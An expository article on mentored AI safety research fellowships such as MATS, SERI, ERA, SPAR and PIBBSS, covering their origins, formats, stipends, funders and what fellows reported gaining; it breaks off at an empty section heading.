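# Mentored research fellowships in AI safety: how they arose, how they work and what they do for fellows and employers

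## What a mentored research fellowship is

A mentored research fellowship in AI safety is a short program in which a newcomer carries out one research project, mentored by an established researcher. Most last between 9 and 16 weeks. Fellows receive a stipend and join a cohort that usually shares an office. If the project goes well, they publish a paper; otherwise they release a dataset, a poster or a long post on a research forum. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate of around 2,000 research fellows for 2026.

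AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a neural network to find out why it produces its outputs. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, or for bad tendencies, such as deceiving its users. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check, and AI control researchers look for safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to get round them. Governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that bind developers. The projects at SPAR, a large part-time program, give a rough idea of the proportions. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, of which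 about 58 were in alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), evaluations and control, about 45 in policy and governance, about 21 in security and 18 in interpretability.

The best-known full-time program is MATS (from "ML Alignment Theory Scholars"), which began in 2021 and runs in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the cohort that starts in January 2027 will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and receive $1,600 a week, plus travel, housing, office space and weekday lunches and dinners. Fellows on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, according to MATS's call for applications. Another program, listed in Larkin's (2026) *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, is LASR Labs in London, where small teams spend 13 weeks taking a project to publication on a stipend of £15,000. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge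 lasts 10 weeks. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month.

MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months beyond the fixed term, and most who apply get one. MATS (2026) estimated that about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program is in the extension.

### From a first course to a first job

People who run or have been through these programs describe a fairly standard route into technical work: BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, MATS, and then a junior research post. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) presents the four programs as levels of increasing difficulty.

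BlueDot Impact teaches free online courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write on their own, then discuss the material on video calls in groups of about eight, led by an expert. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week coding bootcamp in London for about 30 people. Participants do much of their programming in pairs. They build and train their own language model, practise reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), write evaluations, and spend the last week on a small project of their own. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend.

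Many people first do research in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a remote, part-time program that does not require research experience. Participants work on a mentor's project for three months, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week. MATS and the other full-time fellowships come next, and *Roadmap* describes them as effectively full-time research positions already. The junior post that follows may be at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

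No step is a formal requirement for the next. MATS describes its ideal applicant as someone who knows as much as a BlueDot graduate and has done technical research before, generally at postgraduate level, but it accepts applications from any adult. *Roadmap* advises people who can already program and do research to apply straight to the most selective fellowships or to jobs. It also warns that people who start at an earlier step will probably need to do several part-time projects in a row before one produces a strong result.

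### Why the field wanted a middle stage

A course can teach people what the open problems are, but it gives them very little practice in choosing a question, designing an experiment, and recognizing when the experiment can't answer the question. According to *The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline*, the field loses people mainly at the step from learning to research, where participants in programs such as BlueDot and SPAR understand the ideas but few go on to publish peer-reviewed work. In a 2024 talk, *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director of MATS, recalled finishing a physics PhD and finding that "there wasn't much of a pipeline into the field". Kidd described the job of MATS as putting people who already understood the problem in a position to work on it.

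Employers in an older field would hire beginners and train them, but AI safety had few people who could do the training. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and just over a thousand by 2025, so experienced researchers were scarce even after years of fast growth. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. The resulting report, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, describes organisations that had money to hire but nobody free to supervise. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse, so these employers looked for people who needed hardly any guidance. MATS has an obvious interest in this diagnosis, and it presents the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

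MATS had built its program on the same diagnosis. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, wrote that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment research, that reading a curriculum alone served many people worse, and that mentor time was the limiting constraint. They also thought that many capable people were staying out of the field for mundane reasons: they had no contacts who could lead them to a mentor, no peers to discuss research with, too little money, or too little appetite for risk. Most of the format addresses these obstacles, since the program finds the mentor, the cohort supplies the peers, and a stipend for a few months lets people try the work without staking their career on it. Kidd and colleagues were stating beliefs, and they offered no comparison between beginners who had mentors and beginners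 who did not.

A mentored fellowship can make sense even if mentors are scarce, because it requires little of each one. A mentor keeps an ordinary job, gives a fellow an hour or so a week for three months, and doesn't have to hire the fellow afterward, whereas a manager who hires a beginner has to pay a salary and takes on an open-ended duty to teach. The mentor may also benefit. Kidd and colleagues expected fellows to be useful as research assistants and preferred them to spend the first few months on the mentor's research agenda, not their own.

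### Compared with a PhD, an internship and a part-time project

| | Length | Pay | Supervision | Who chooses the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time fellowship | 9 to 16 weeks, often with an extension | Stipend, often with housing or meals | Mentor, usually for an hour or more a week; some programs add a research manager | Mentor, fellow or both |
| PhD | Usually three to six years | Stipend for most students in the sciences | An academic adviser, over years | Student, within the adviser's field and funding |
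| Industry internship | Usually about three months | Salary | A manager at the company, often in daily contact | Employer |
| Part-time remote project | About three months at 5 to 20 hours a week | Usually none | Mentor, remotely | Mentor proposes; applicants pick from a list |

MATS compares applying to its streams (a stream is the set of fellows and projects under one mentor or group of mentors) to approaching PhD supervisors. The relationship is similar, but a fellowship takes much less time. The main MATS program runs for 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, or 480 hours, roughly a quarter of a working year. A SPAR participant works 65 to 260 hours over a round. MATS promises fellows at least an hour a week of meetings with their mentor, or at least 12 hours over the main program, not counting messages. A part-time mentor does not necessarily give less time. SPAR tells prospective mentors to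 expect 2 to 10 hours of supervision a week, though they may divide it among several people.

A fellowship does not end in a degree. MATS discourages applications from people who mainly want an academic credential or a line on a résumé, though employers treat the fellowships as a hiring signal.

How much freedom fellows have to choose their topic depends on the mentor, so a fellowship can resemble either an internship or the freer kind of PhD. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the program page for the cohort that ran from September to December, describes several arrangements. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. In two of the biosecurity streams, mentor and fellow start by discussing a short list of projects. Another biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to define their own project, subject to agreement, and offers two half-hour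 meetings a week on strategy but does not debug code. At Anthropic, mentors hold a pitch session at the start of the program, and fellows can pitch ideas too. Fellows then try projects out for about a week before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions.

### A fellow's week

Boyd Kane was a fellow in the MATS cohort of January to March 2026, under Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (Kane, 2026) describes a week centered on a Thursday morning meeting with the mentors. In just under an hour, Kane and a teammate presented the past week's experiments on slides, discussed the results and planned the next week. The team then had lunch. The feedback was precise and sometimes deflating, since it could show that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. On other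 days the mentors were busy with their own jobs and answered questions on Slack when they could. Kane advises fellows to reply to these messages quickly.

Kane spent most of the remaining time running experiments. At first Kane left jobs to run overnight, then realised that 32 processors do as much computing in half an hour as two do in eight hours, and started getting results the same morning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the code quickly, but Kane had to check its scientific method. When asked to set up a blind comparison of two datasets, it would often put the name of the behaviour the reviewer was supposed to guess in the file name.

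A fellow at MATS also meets with a research manager, a program employee who helps with planning and getting unstuck. *About my Job*, a former London research manager's account of the work, describes a usual meeting of about 30 minutes a week, covering the fellow's progress and well-being, plans for experiments, goals for the coming week, and what the fellow needs to ask the mentor. The program also includes seminars, short talks by other fellows, social events and many shared meals. Conversation at meals can help the research. Kane learned over dinner that other people were already pursuing two promising ideas, and thinks this saved the team from two dead ends.

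Fellows can work more than the official 40 hours. Kane usually worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, and at first thought this was normal. According to a footnote added later, most of the fellows Kane asked thought those hours were longer than average.

Fellows' work also changes over the term. Kane's team spent about five of the twelve weeks looking for a project worth doing, while Kane estimates that most teams took no more than two. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan around the middle of the program and present their results at a symposium at the end. The winter 2026 cohort had 87 fellows, and according to MATS, all of them contributed to the poster session on March 28. Kane and another fellow, Jo Jiao, also gave a talk on a fine-tuning method that can reveal when language models are misaligned.

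### Who pays

Philanthropists pay for most of this. The largest funder of AI safety work, according to 80,000 Hours, is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. Older grants and program documents use that name. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014 and works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

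Open Philanthropy's early support for MATS went through partner organisations. Its *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records a grant of $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI company collaborating on the program. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,240,840 to another partner, AI Safety Support.

MATS also names as funders the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. AI companies pay for the fellowships they run themselves. Independent programs depend heavily on a few donors. MATS, for example, wrote that it could not run its upcoming cohorts without Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview.

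## The existential-risk summer programs, 2020 to 2023

The first mentored cohorts covered existential risk, meaning any threat that could kill everyone or permanently destroy civilisation. Groups at Oxford, Stanford and Cambridge ran them as summer programs in 2020 and 2021. Some fellows worked on advanced AI, and others on pandemics, nuclear war or extreme climate change. The organisers wanted to give people a first experience of research, let them find out whether it suited them, and introduce them to others with the same concerns.

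### Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, ran a six-week remote fellowship in summer 2020. About 300 people applied, the institute interviewed about 50, and 27 took part. According to the institute's page for applicants, *Summer Research Fellowship*, each fellow led a project on a question relevant to the long-term future and aimed to produce a research article or something similar. Mentors came from the institute's Research Scholars Programme, whose members studied "macrostrategy", or which present actions matter most for the long run.

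The institute considered applicants ranging from those who had not yet started university to those with doctorates. It looked for good judgment about which directions to pursue, clear thinking and writing, interesting ideas, and the ability to work independently. Six weeks is too short to teach much of this, so the fellowship suited people who could already work alone and wanted to try a new subject.

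The institute did not open the fellowship in 2021. Several of its staff helped Stanford run a similar program instead.

### Stanford

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of an undergraduate course called "Preventing Human Extinction", taught by Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, a scholar of science and technology. The course had about 100 students in its second year. Luby and Edwards launched SERI in May 2020 with other Stanford groups, including the local effective altruists, who use evidence to try to do the most good. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), SERI offered undergraduates $7,500 each for summer projects, and Open Philanthropy provided enough money for 10 to 20 of them.

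Applicants had to find a mentor and write a project proposal before they applied. Scores did, proposing work on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change. The rule was hardest on people without contacts, whom the founders of MATS later hoped to reach by finding mentors for them. A Stanford undergraduate could at least approach a professor on campus. By 2022, when SERI was taking applicants from outside Stanford, it no longer asked for a proposal, and its staff matched fellows with mentors.

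In 2021, SERI opened its summer program to applicants worldwide and ran it virtually for ten weeks. In its call for applications, SERI said junior researchers had few other internships on existential risk to choose from that summer. Open Philanthropy recommended a $210,000 grant for the stipends, enough for 28 fellows at the 2020 rate. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups. Good Ventures records a later $400,000 grant for the same program.

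*Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*, from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), features nine of that year's projects, including a model of a bird flu outbreak among humans, a study of balanced diets for a world with too little sunlight to grow normal crops, and a study of public opinion on nuclear risk in India. Two others were in machine learning and one was on China's AI policy. MATS also started inside SERI that year, as a separate program only for AI alignment.

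The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) later limited its summer fellowship to Stanford students again. For summer 2026, it offered them $8,000 for ten weeks of full-time research on campus, with weekly advice from a mentor and a poster at the end. The subjects still included nuclear war, pandemics, AI and climate change.

### Cambridge

Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021, and it ran its first summer program that year. The 2022 program looked much more like a present-day fellowship than SERI's did. Fellows came to Cambridge for ten weeks, lived in a college and worked in a shared office. CERI paid them £5,600 and covered housing, food and travel. Each fellow met weekly with a mentor, and there were trips to Oxford and London to meet other researchers.

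CERI judged applicants on their motivation to reduce existential risk as well as on their ability. About 650 people applied for 24 places. More than 60% of the fellows were undergraduates, according to Nandini Shiralkar's *Announcing ERA* (2022).

The program divided its projects into AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk, extreme climate change, and a miscellaneous group. One fellow studied why neural networks sometimes generalise in surprising ways. Another examined how research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might affect other catastrophic risks. Oscar Delaney and Hanna Pálya looked for better ways to screen synthetic DNA orders, so that companies would not unknowingly supply the ingredients of a dangerous virus. *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, names smallpox as one such virus. Delaney and Pálya's mentors included a researcher at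 the centre. Fellows presented their work at a symposium in September, but the organisers kept some talks offline, in some cases because the information might be hazardous. In a note on the symposium, CERI said it cared more about preparing fellows for later careers than about what they produced that summer.

In December 2022 the fellowship separated from CERI and became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). CERI went back to being a student group. The new name was partly meant to avoid confusion, since the field already had SERI, CERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI. Shiralkar also wanted to be free to run the program outside Cambridge one day.

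ERA's first summer, in 2023, lasted eight weeks. Fellows submitted an abstract after the first week, presented their progress in the fifth and gave a final talk in the eighth. Each field had its own research manager, who met weekly with each of its fellows (Shiralkar, 2023, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*). Delaney and Pálya were on the staff by then, managing the biosecurity fellows.

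ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, interviewed 80 and took 31, according to ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*. It had planned for about 20 fellows but added remote places because so many applicants were good. Nearly half of the applications were for AI (167 for governance and 127 for technical work), compared with 100 for climate change, 96 for biosecurity and 51 for nuclear risk. The organisers thought several applicants were overqualified, which suggests they had junior fellows in mind. They also considered favouring people with no other good options that summer, since the program might make more difference to them, but decided not to ask about alternatives because applicants would have had a reason to make them sound worse.

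Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records a grant of £661,720. If all of it went on the 2023 summer, that was about £21,000 per fellow. About £4,800 of that was the fellow's pay, and the rest would have had to cover housing, food, travel, the office and a sizeable staff.

### What fellows said they gained

The best evidence on these programs comes from summer 2022, when organisers at Stanford, Cambridge and CHERI, a similar program in Switzerland, asked their fellows the same questions at the start, middle and end. Of the 78 fellows across the three programs, 50 answered the last survey, but the organisers could match only 25 of those to answers from the start.

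Fellows were already committed when they arrived, on average putting the chance that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to existential risk at about 80%. This did not measurably rise over the summer, perhaps because it couldn't rise much, given that CERI, for one, had selected people for their motivation. About two-thirds of the fellows in the University of Chicago's own program that summer were new to effective altruism or existential risk, and its organiser reported a dramatic increase in how important those newcomers thought the subject was. CHERI had also deliberately admitted some people who knew less about the subject, and its fellows changed their minds more, in both directions.

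The answers about research skill are harder to interpret. Fellows named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the summer, and thought they had learned slightly more than they would have in an academic internship of the same length. But they felt no more comfortable taking on a large research project than they had at the start. They may have become better researchers while also finding out how difficult research is, or they may have improved less than they thought. Mentors' ratings could have helped settle this, but the survey asked only the fellows.

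Fellows valued the people they met at least as much as the research. Those who attended at least partly in person left with about ten other fellows they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with about four for fully remote fellows. Fellows were not randomly assigned to the two formats, so some of the gap may come from differences between the programs or the people who chose to travel. A week or two together seemed to provide most of the benefit of attending in person.

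ERA's survey the next year had similar results. Fellows rated their gains at 8.4 out of 10 for knowledge and 7.1 for research skills. The program held 34 talks and discussions in eight weeks, many of them about existential risk in general, and ERA acknowledged that fellows wanted more training in the methods their projects needed. ERA had also intended to hold more networking events toward the end, but August was a bad time for them, and by then fellows wanted to focus on their research.

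Much less is known about what fellows did afterward. In 2023, ERA guessed that roughly 80% of its former fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk, and that 60% were doing research directly. The organisers based these estimates on personal contact and "rough googling". Most alumni were still studying for degrees, and the organisers said they had low confidence that fellows would stay in the field.

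When ERA published six alumni stories later that year, it warned that they were not a representative sample. It was carrying out an impact evaluation, which it said it might publish. Neither that evaluation nor any figures on the careers of SERI's summer fellows appear to be public. ERA now reports in *Alumni outcomes* that it has supported more than 200 people, and it names 27 of them with their employers, which include the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Apollo Research. The list shows that some fellows went on to prominent jobs, but not how many did or whether they would have got those jobs without the fellowship.

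### Why ERA narrowed to AI

In 2024 ERA dropped its other subjects and asked only for projects on AI safety and governance in its call for that summer's fellowship. It said it wanted to direct its resources toward "an increasingly capable emerging technology" and suggested that people interested in other risks apply to Chicago.

A former ERA research manager for AI governance pointed out that AI was already becoming more capable in 2023, and asked what had changed. An organiser replied that ERA could easily find mentors because Cambridge had a great deal of AI expertise, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and David Krueger's AI safety lab. The organiser added that ERA's AI fellows had done especially well, and that four of the six alumni stories were about people who had continued to work on AI safety. The organiser thought that junior people could make a mark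 in AI more easily than in an established field such as nuclear policy or climate change.

The former manager was not convinced, because the AI fellows had been significantly more senior on average, some with years of work experience. There were also more of them, and many more AI jobs had opened up in the past year. The Cambridge research centres had existed throughout. A second former manager, who had looked after the climate fellows, added that there had been only seven of them, most of whom had finished the previous summer and had barely had time to find jobs. In one of the other non-AI fields, three-quarters of the 2022 fellows now had jobs or PhD offers in AI risk, a record about as good as that of the AI fellows.

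These objections seem right about the track record. Six hand-picked stories can't show that fellows in one field did better than those in another, particularly when the fellows joined at different stages of their careers. The argument about jobs is stronger, and the second critic mostly accepted it. A newcomer who finished the fellowship in 2024 could find a junior post far more easily in AI safety than in, say, nuclear risk.

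But the critic also pointed out that if jobs in AI safety were easy to find, many of the AI fellows might have found one without ERA, or taken one from somebody almost as good. Fellows in the other fields tended to know less about existential risk when they arrived, so the program might have changed their plans more. The critic thought these considerations probably favoured AI on balance, but was far from sure. To settle the question, ERA would have needed to know what its rejected applicants went on to do, and it had published nothing on that.

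The change also reduced fellows' contact with people from other fields. In 2023 fellows from different fields had attended one another's talks and reading groups, and many rated their conversations with each other as the best part of the summer. ERA has since brought back biological risk in a limited form. *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes a separate eight-week program on biological risks that advances in AI may make worse.

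Over the same years the Cambridge program became a better-paid position for more experienced people:

| | CERI, 2022 | ERA, 2023 | ERA, 2024 | ERA, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Pay for the whole program | £5,600 | About £4,800 | About £5,250 | £10,000 |
| Housing | Free | Free for fellows in Cambridge | Free | Not provided |
| Subjects | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, climate, other | The same | AI safety and governance | Technical AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance |

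Most fellows in 2022 were undergraduates. Only three of the 30 people listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* describe themselves as current undergraduates. The others include a former US diplomat, a data analyst who had spent 13 years at Meta, a nuclear safeguards specialist and several doctoral students.

### Whose question the fellow works on

Later AI fellowships adopted much of CERI and ERA's format, including the research manager and the closing symposium. They differ more in who chooses a fellow's research topic.

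In the 2022 survey, most Cambridge fellows said that more than half of their project idea was their own, while nearly every Stanford fellow said less than half was. ERA encouraged this independence because it hoped to produce people who could set a research agenda, and thought they would learn to do so by developing their own ideas and discovering the limits of those ideas. The founders of MATS, by contrast, wanted fellows to start on the mentor's agenda.

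MATS applicants choose among streams, so they know from the start which mentors they might work with. ERA still admits fellows first, then helps them work out a direction and looks for a mentor to fit it, without promising anyone a particular mentor. A fellow with an unusual question has a better chance under this system. But ERA has to find a suitable expert for each of the 30 to 35 people it plans to take in winter 2027, and it can't know exactly what expertise it needs until it has chosen them.

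## How MATS began, 2021 to 2022

MATS started in autumn 2021 as a small project within SERI. Its organisers, who included Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, wanted more people to work on what they called alignment theory. Reading groups already taught newcomers about alignment, but people who finished one had no obvious way to start working on it. The organisers had one mentor to offer them, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

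### The six-week trial

The organisers found the first participants through recommendations rather than an open call. They asked people who led groups on AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge course that later became BlueDot Impact, to suggest promising participants, and then interviewed the people suggested. Those they chose began a paid six-week trial at 10 hours a week.

Participants first worked through Hubinger's reading list. Hubinger had also picked out pieces of research, mostly posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. Each participant signed up for one piece, wrote a clearer and shorter account of it, and then extended it. The organisers expected 10 to 15 new posts and planned to publish a couple a day between December 7 and 17.

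Hubinger used the posts to decide who would go on to do original research. The organisers also asked readers to vote and comment, and readers Hubinger knew could offer to mentor the writer of a post they especially liked. An exercise like this probably shows whether someone understands a hard argument well enough to explain and extend it. It gives less evidence of whether they can find a good question of their own, which the next stage did not require because participants chose from Hubinger's list of problems.

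Five people reached that stage and spent two months on research, and they could get more time if Hubinger thought the work was good. One of them was Ryan Kidd, who later told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the whole programme was "pretty informal". Kidd had run an effective altruism group at university for several years, and gave the organisers recommendations while visiting Berkeley. They invited Kidd to help run the next round. Zhang then left to start the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Warlop stayed on for a time, and Christian Smith joined Kidd as co-director.

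### Why theory

The organisers had no exact definition of alignment theory, but they meant research that used reasoning from first principles instead of experiments. For example, a theorist might ask under what conditions a system trained by reward would come to pursue a goal of its own, and try to answer by argument rather than by training systems and observing them.

In 2022, the organizers called alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers did not yet agree on its basic questions and methods. This suggests why they began with theory, since it is hard to design a useful experiment before knowing what to test. They also hoped that theorists who shared housing and an office would give each other new ideas. Theory suited Hubinger too, and the program would not have existed without him.

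Nobody knew which approach to AI safety would work, so the organisers wanted to support many approaches that would not all fail for the same reason. They needed more mentors to do this.

### The summer 2022 design

On April 27, 2022, Kidd and colleagues announced a second round with six mentors and three phases. From June 6, participants would spend four weeks reading about a current line of alignment research and discussing it online, again for about 10 hours a week. They would then do a two-week research sprint with a mentor to find out whether they suited each other. If that went well, they would move to Berkeley on July 25 for eight weeks of intensive research. This order saved mentors time because participants needed little from them until the sprint, and a poor match would occupy a mentor for two weeks instead of ten.

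The organisers also wanted to remove the obstacles that they thought kept capable people out of the field. One was a lack of contacts, which they addressed through the application form. Until then, newcomers had often found mentors by sending cold emails or meeting them at conferences, according to *April 2023*, a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). MATS instead had each mentor write questions that would be enough to identify people they would be happy to work with, so mentors could choose strangers based on their answers.

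Fellows had a shared office, shared housing and events with other researchers in the Bay Area. The organisers had also provided an office and housing for the pilot, and thought that collaborations there already looked promising. Participants got $6,000 for completing the online phases and $16,000 at the end of the program, with housing and other expenses paid. Mentors could also recommend a fellow for further funding.

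The program served risk-averse people less well. A reader of the announcement pointed out that a student who turned down other summer plans might be dropped after the sprint, in mid-July, and that cautious people might not apply at all. The reader suggested that participants do two or three shorter sprints, much as students in some PhD programs rotate through labs, and fail only if every mentor rejected them. Alternatively, MATS could guarantee unmatched participants other paid work, such as writing summaries of AI safety research. The reader thought the existing plan was fine only if more than 90% of participants would get through, few would suit more than one project, and a two-week sprint was worth much more than a one-week sprint. The reader doubted the last two conditions. In summer 2023, 60 of the 69 people who started the training phase (87%) went on to research, and only two mentors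 were still making cuts at that point. By then, the risk of being dropped was small for most fellows, but it depended on which mentors they had applied to.

The organisers were also strict about admissions. "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant," they wrote. This was in tension with their belief that many capable people lacked only contacts and money, because a strict filter would turn some of those people away again. But a weak fellow would use up scarce mentor time. The organisers let mentors leave whenever they wanted and were willing to change the program to suit them. They also hoped that fellows would eventually become mentors, which would ease the mentor shortage.

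### From one mentor to seventeen

Kidd chose the mentors for summer 2022, mostly people whose writing had influenced Kidd or who spent time at the Berkeley office where Kidd was working. The six announced mentors were Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong, and Mark Xu joined later. MATS calls this its first full-scale program and counts 31 fellows. The online part took five weeks instead of the planned six.

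Looking back, Kidd thought this was a very arbitrary way to influence the future of a field. The program already had about 30 participants and soon had funding for 60, so its choice of mentors could affect for years which research directions grew. Some people in AI safety worried that the field was too young to take in many newcomers, who might spread bad ideas. Kidd disagreed with parts of that argument but took the choice of mentors more seriously afterward, and MATS later consulted a panel of experts.

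In October, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) opened applications for a winter cohort and listed 17 mentors, including Neel Nanda, Owain Evans, Victoria Krakovna, Richard Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy. Each stream had its own selection questions, and the organisers warned that some were hard. Applicants to the stream run by Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar had to attempt either a group of three problems or a single problem that began "Solve alignment given these relaxations". Applicants could apply to several streams, but the organisers suggested that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. People could also propose their own projects, though the organisers expected to accept fewer of them.

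MATS began by teaching people to work on one researcher's list of problems. A year later, it aimed for fellows to leave with a research direction of their own. Mentors chose the initial directions and met fellows for one or two hours a week, and fellows were supposed to become more independent as the program went on.

### Who paid for the growth

| | Pilot, 2021–22 | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
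|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 5 | 31 | 58 |
| Mentors | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Online phase | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Main research phase | 2 months | 8 weeks | 2 months |
| Open Philanthropy grants | $195,000 | $1,008,127 | $3,585,268 |

MATS's first funding came in November 2021, when Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit that also handled the money for SERI's summer fellowship. Open Philanthropy recommended about five times as much for the second cohort. For the third, it recommended $2,047,268 through the Berkeley nonprofit and $1,538,000 through AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy's funding grew about eighteenfold in a year, faster than the number of fellows.

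The Long-Term Future Fund was the other main early supporter. As Bergal and colleagues record, it gave Zhang $3,600 in February 2022 to run the mentorship program with Hubinger, and it gave MATS $316,000 that June. It also offered to pay the winter fellows' stipends, because SERI had no money for them. But about 45% of the fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so MATS had fewer independent sources of support than it had donors.

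Money for AI safety was unusually plentiful in summer 2022, partly because of the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kidd told Haimes that MATS never took FTX money and was one of the few projects from that period to survive. Fellows who wanted to work independently after the program were more exposed to a loss of funding. In October the organisers suggested that they might apply to the Long-Term Future Fund or the Future Fund, but FTX collapsed the following month, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards for grants at the end of the year as money became scarcer.

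MATS had no jobs to offer. Bergal and colleagues considered that a disadvantage compared with an internship, which can lead to a job under a manager, though many fellows had won grants from the fund or continued with the same mentor. Kidd remembers that a great many people moved to the Bay Area that summer and very few found jobs. By winter 2023–24, MATS was short of funds and offered $12,000 for the training and research phases, down from $22,000 in 2022. It had asked alumni for the lowest amount they would have accepted, and the median answer was quite low.

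### From theory to experiments

Experimental work was already prominent in the winter 2022–23 cohort. According to MATS, fellows organised their own study groups on linear algebra and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network part by part. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered odd text strings that made language models behave erratically. That result was the main reason the Long-Term Future Fund later gave Rumbelow $195,000 to start an interpretability company. Open Philanthropy had given the MATS pilot the same amount.

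In summer 2023, about a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models could do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. A reader worried that fellows were favouring projects with quick, clear results over more speculative work. MATS replied that it was now mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on AI systems built with roughly today's methods, and that projects that "touch reality" often had the highest expected value. It still supported some theory, partly as a hedge and partly because a neglected idea might change the field. The following winter's cohort was its most experimental yet.

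MATS seems to have believed in this change, but its funders may have encouraged it. In 2023 MATS acknowledged that its choice of mentors depended somewhat on its funders' preferences. It said it largely agreed with them, but wanted more donors so it could make more speculative bets. Kidd told Haimes that in the early days Open Philanthropy's staff had more often discussed the kinds of research they wanted to support. Kidd had tried to understand how they made decisions, and had recruited people like the experts they consulted to help MATS choose mentors. Haimes saw this as a warning sign. Kidd denied that funding determined the choice, saying MATS had not consulted the funder about mentors for at least two and a half years. Even without being consulted, a funder keeps some influence when a program picks judges the funder already trusts.

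In summer 2023, MATS declined only about two of the people who offered to mentor, which is some evidence that it did not simply turn theorists away. But it also decided how many fellows each mentor could have, and theorists who expected a refusal may never have offered.

### A new name and a separate organisation

MATS separated from SERI in stages. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy still described it as SERI's program. By late October, when MATS was taking applications for the winter, it called itself "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". In its November 2023 grants, Open Philanthropy did not mention SERI and called the program "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". The added ampersand meant that alignment work no longer had to be theory.

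Other organisations continued to handle MATS's money for a while. In early 2024, MATS described itself on its home page as an initiative supported by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The next Open Philanthropy grants, worth $3,382,029 and for the sixth and seventh cohorts, went directly to a new organisation, MATS Research.

The Alignment Forum's *MATS Program* entry still used the name with the ampersand at the end of December 2024. The forum now gives the name as "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security", as does *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a 2026 analysis. The initials are the same, but the name no longer includes "theory" or "scholars".

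## PIBBSS and the recruitment of researchers from other sciences

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began at about the same time as MATS but looked for people who already knew how to do research in other fields, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy and economics. Nora Ammann and a co-founder known as TJ set it up in 2021 and ran the first fellowship in summer 2022. They paired fellows with alignment researchers for three months.

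### The bet

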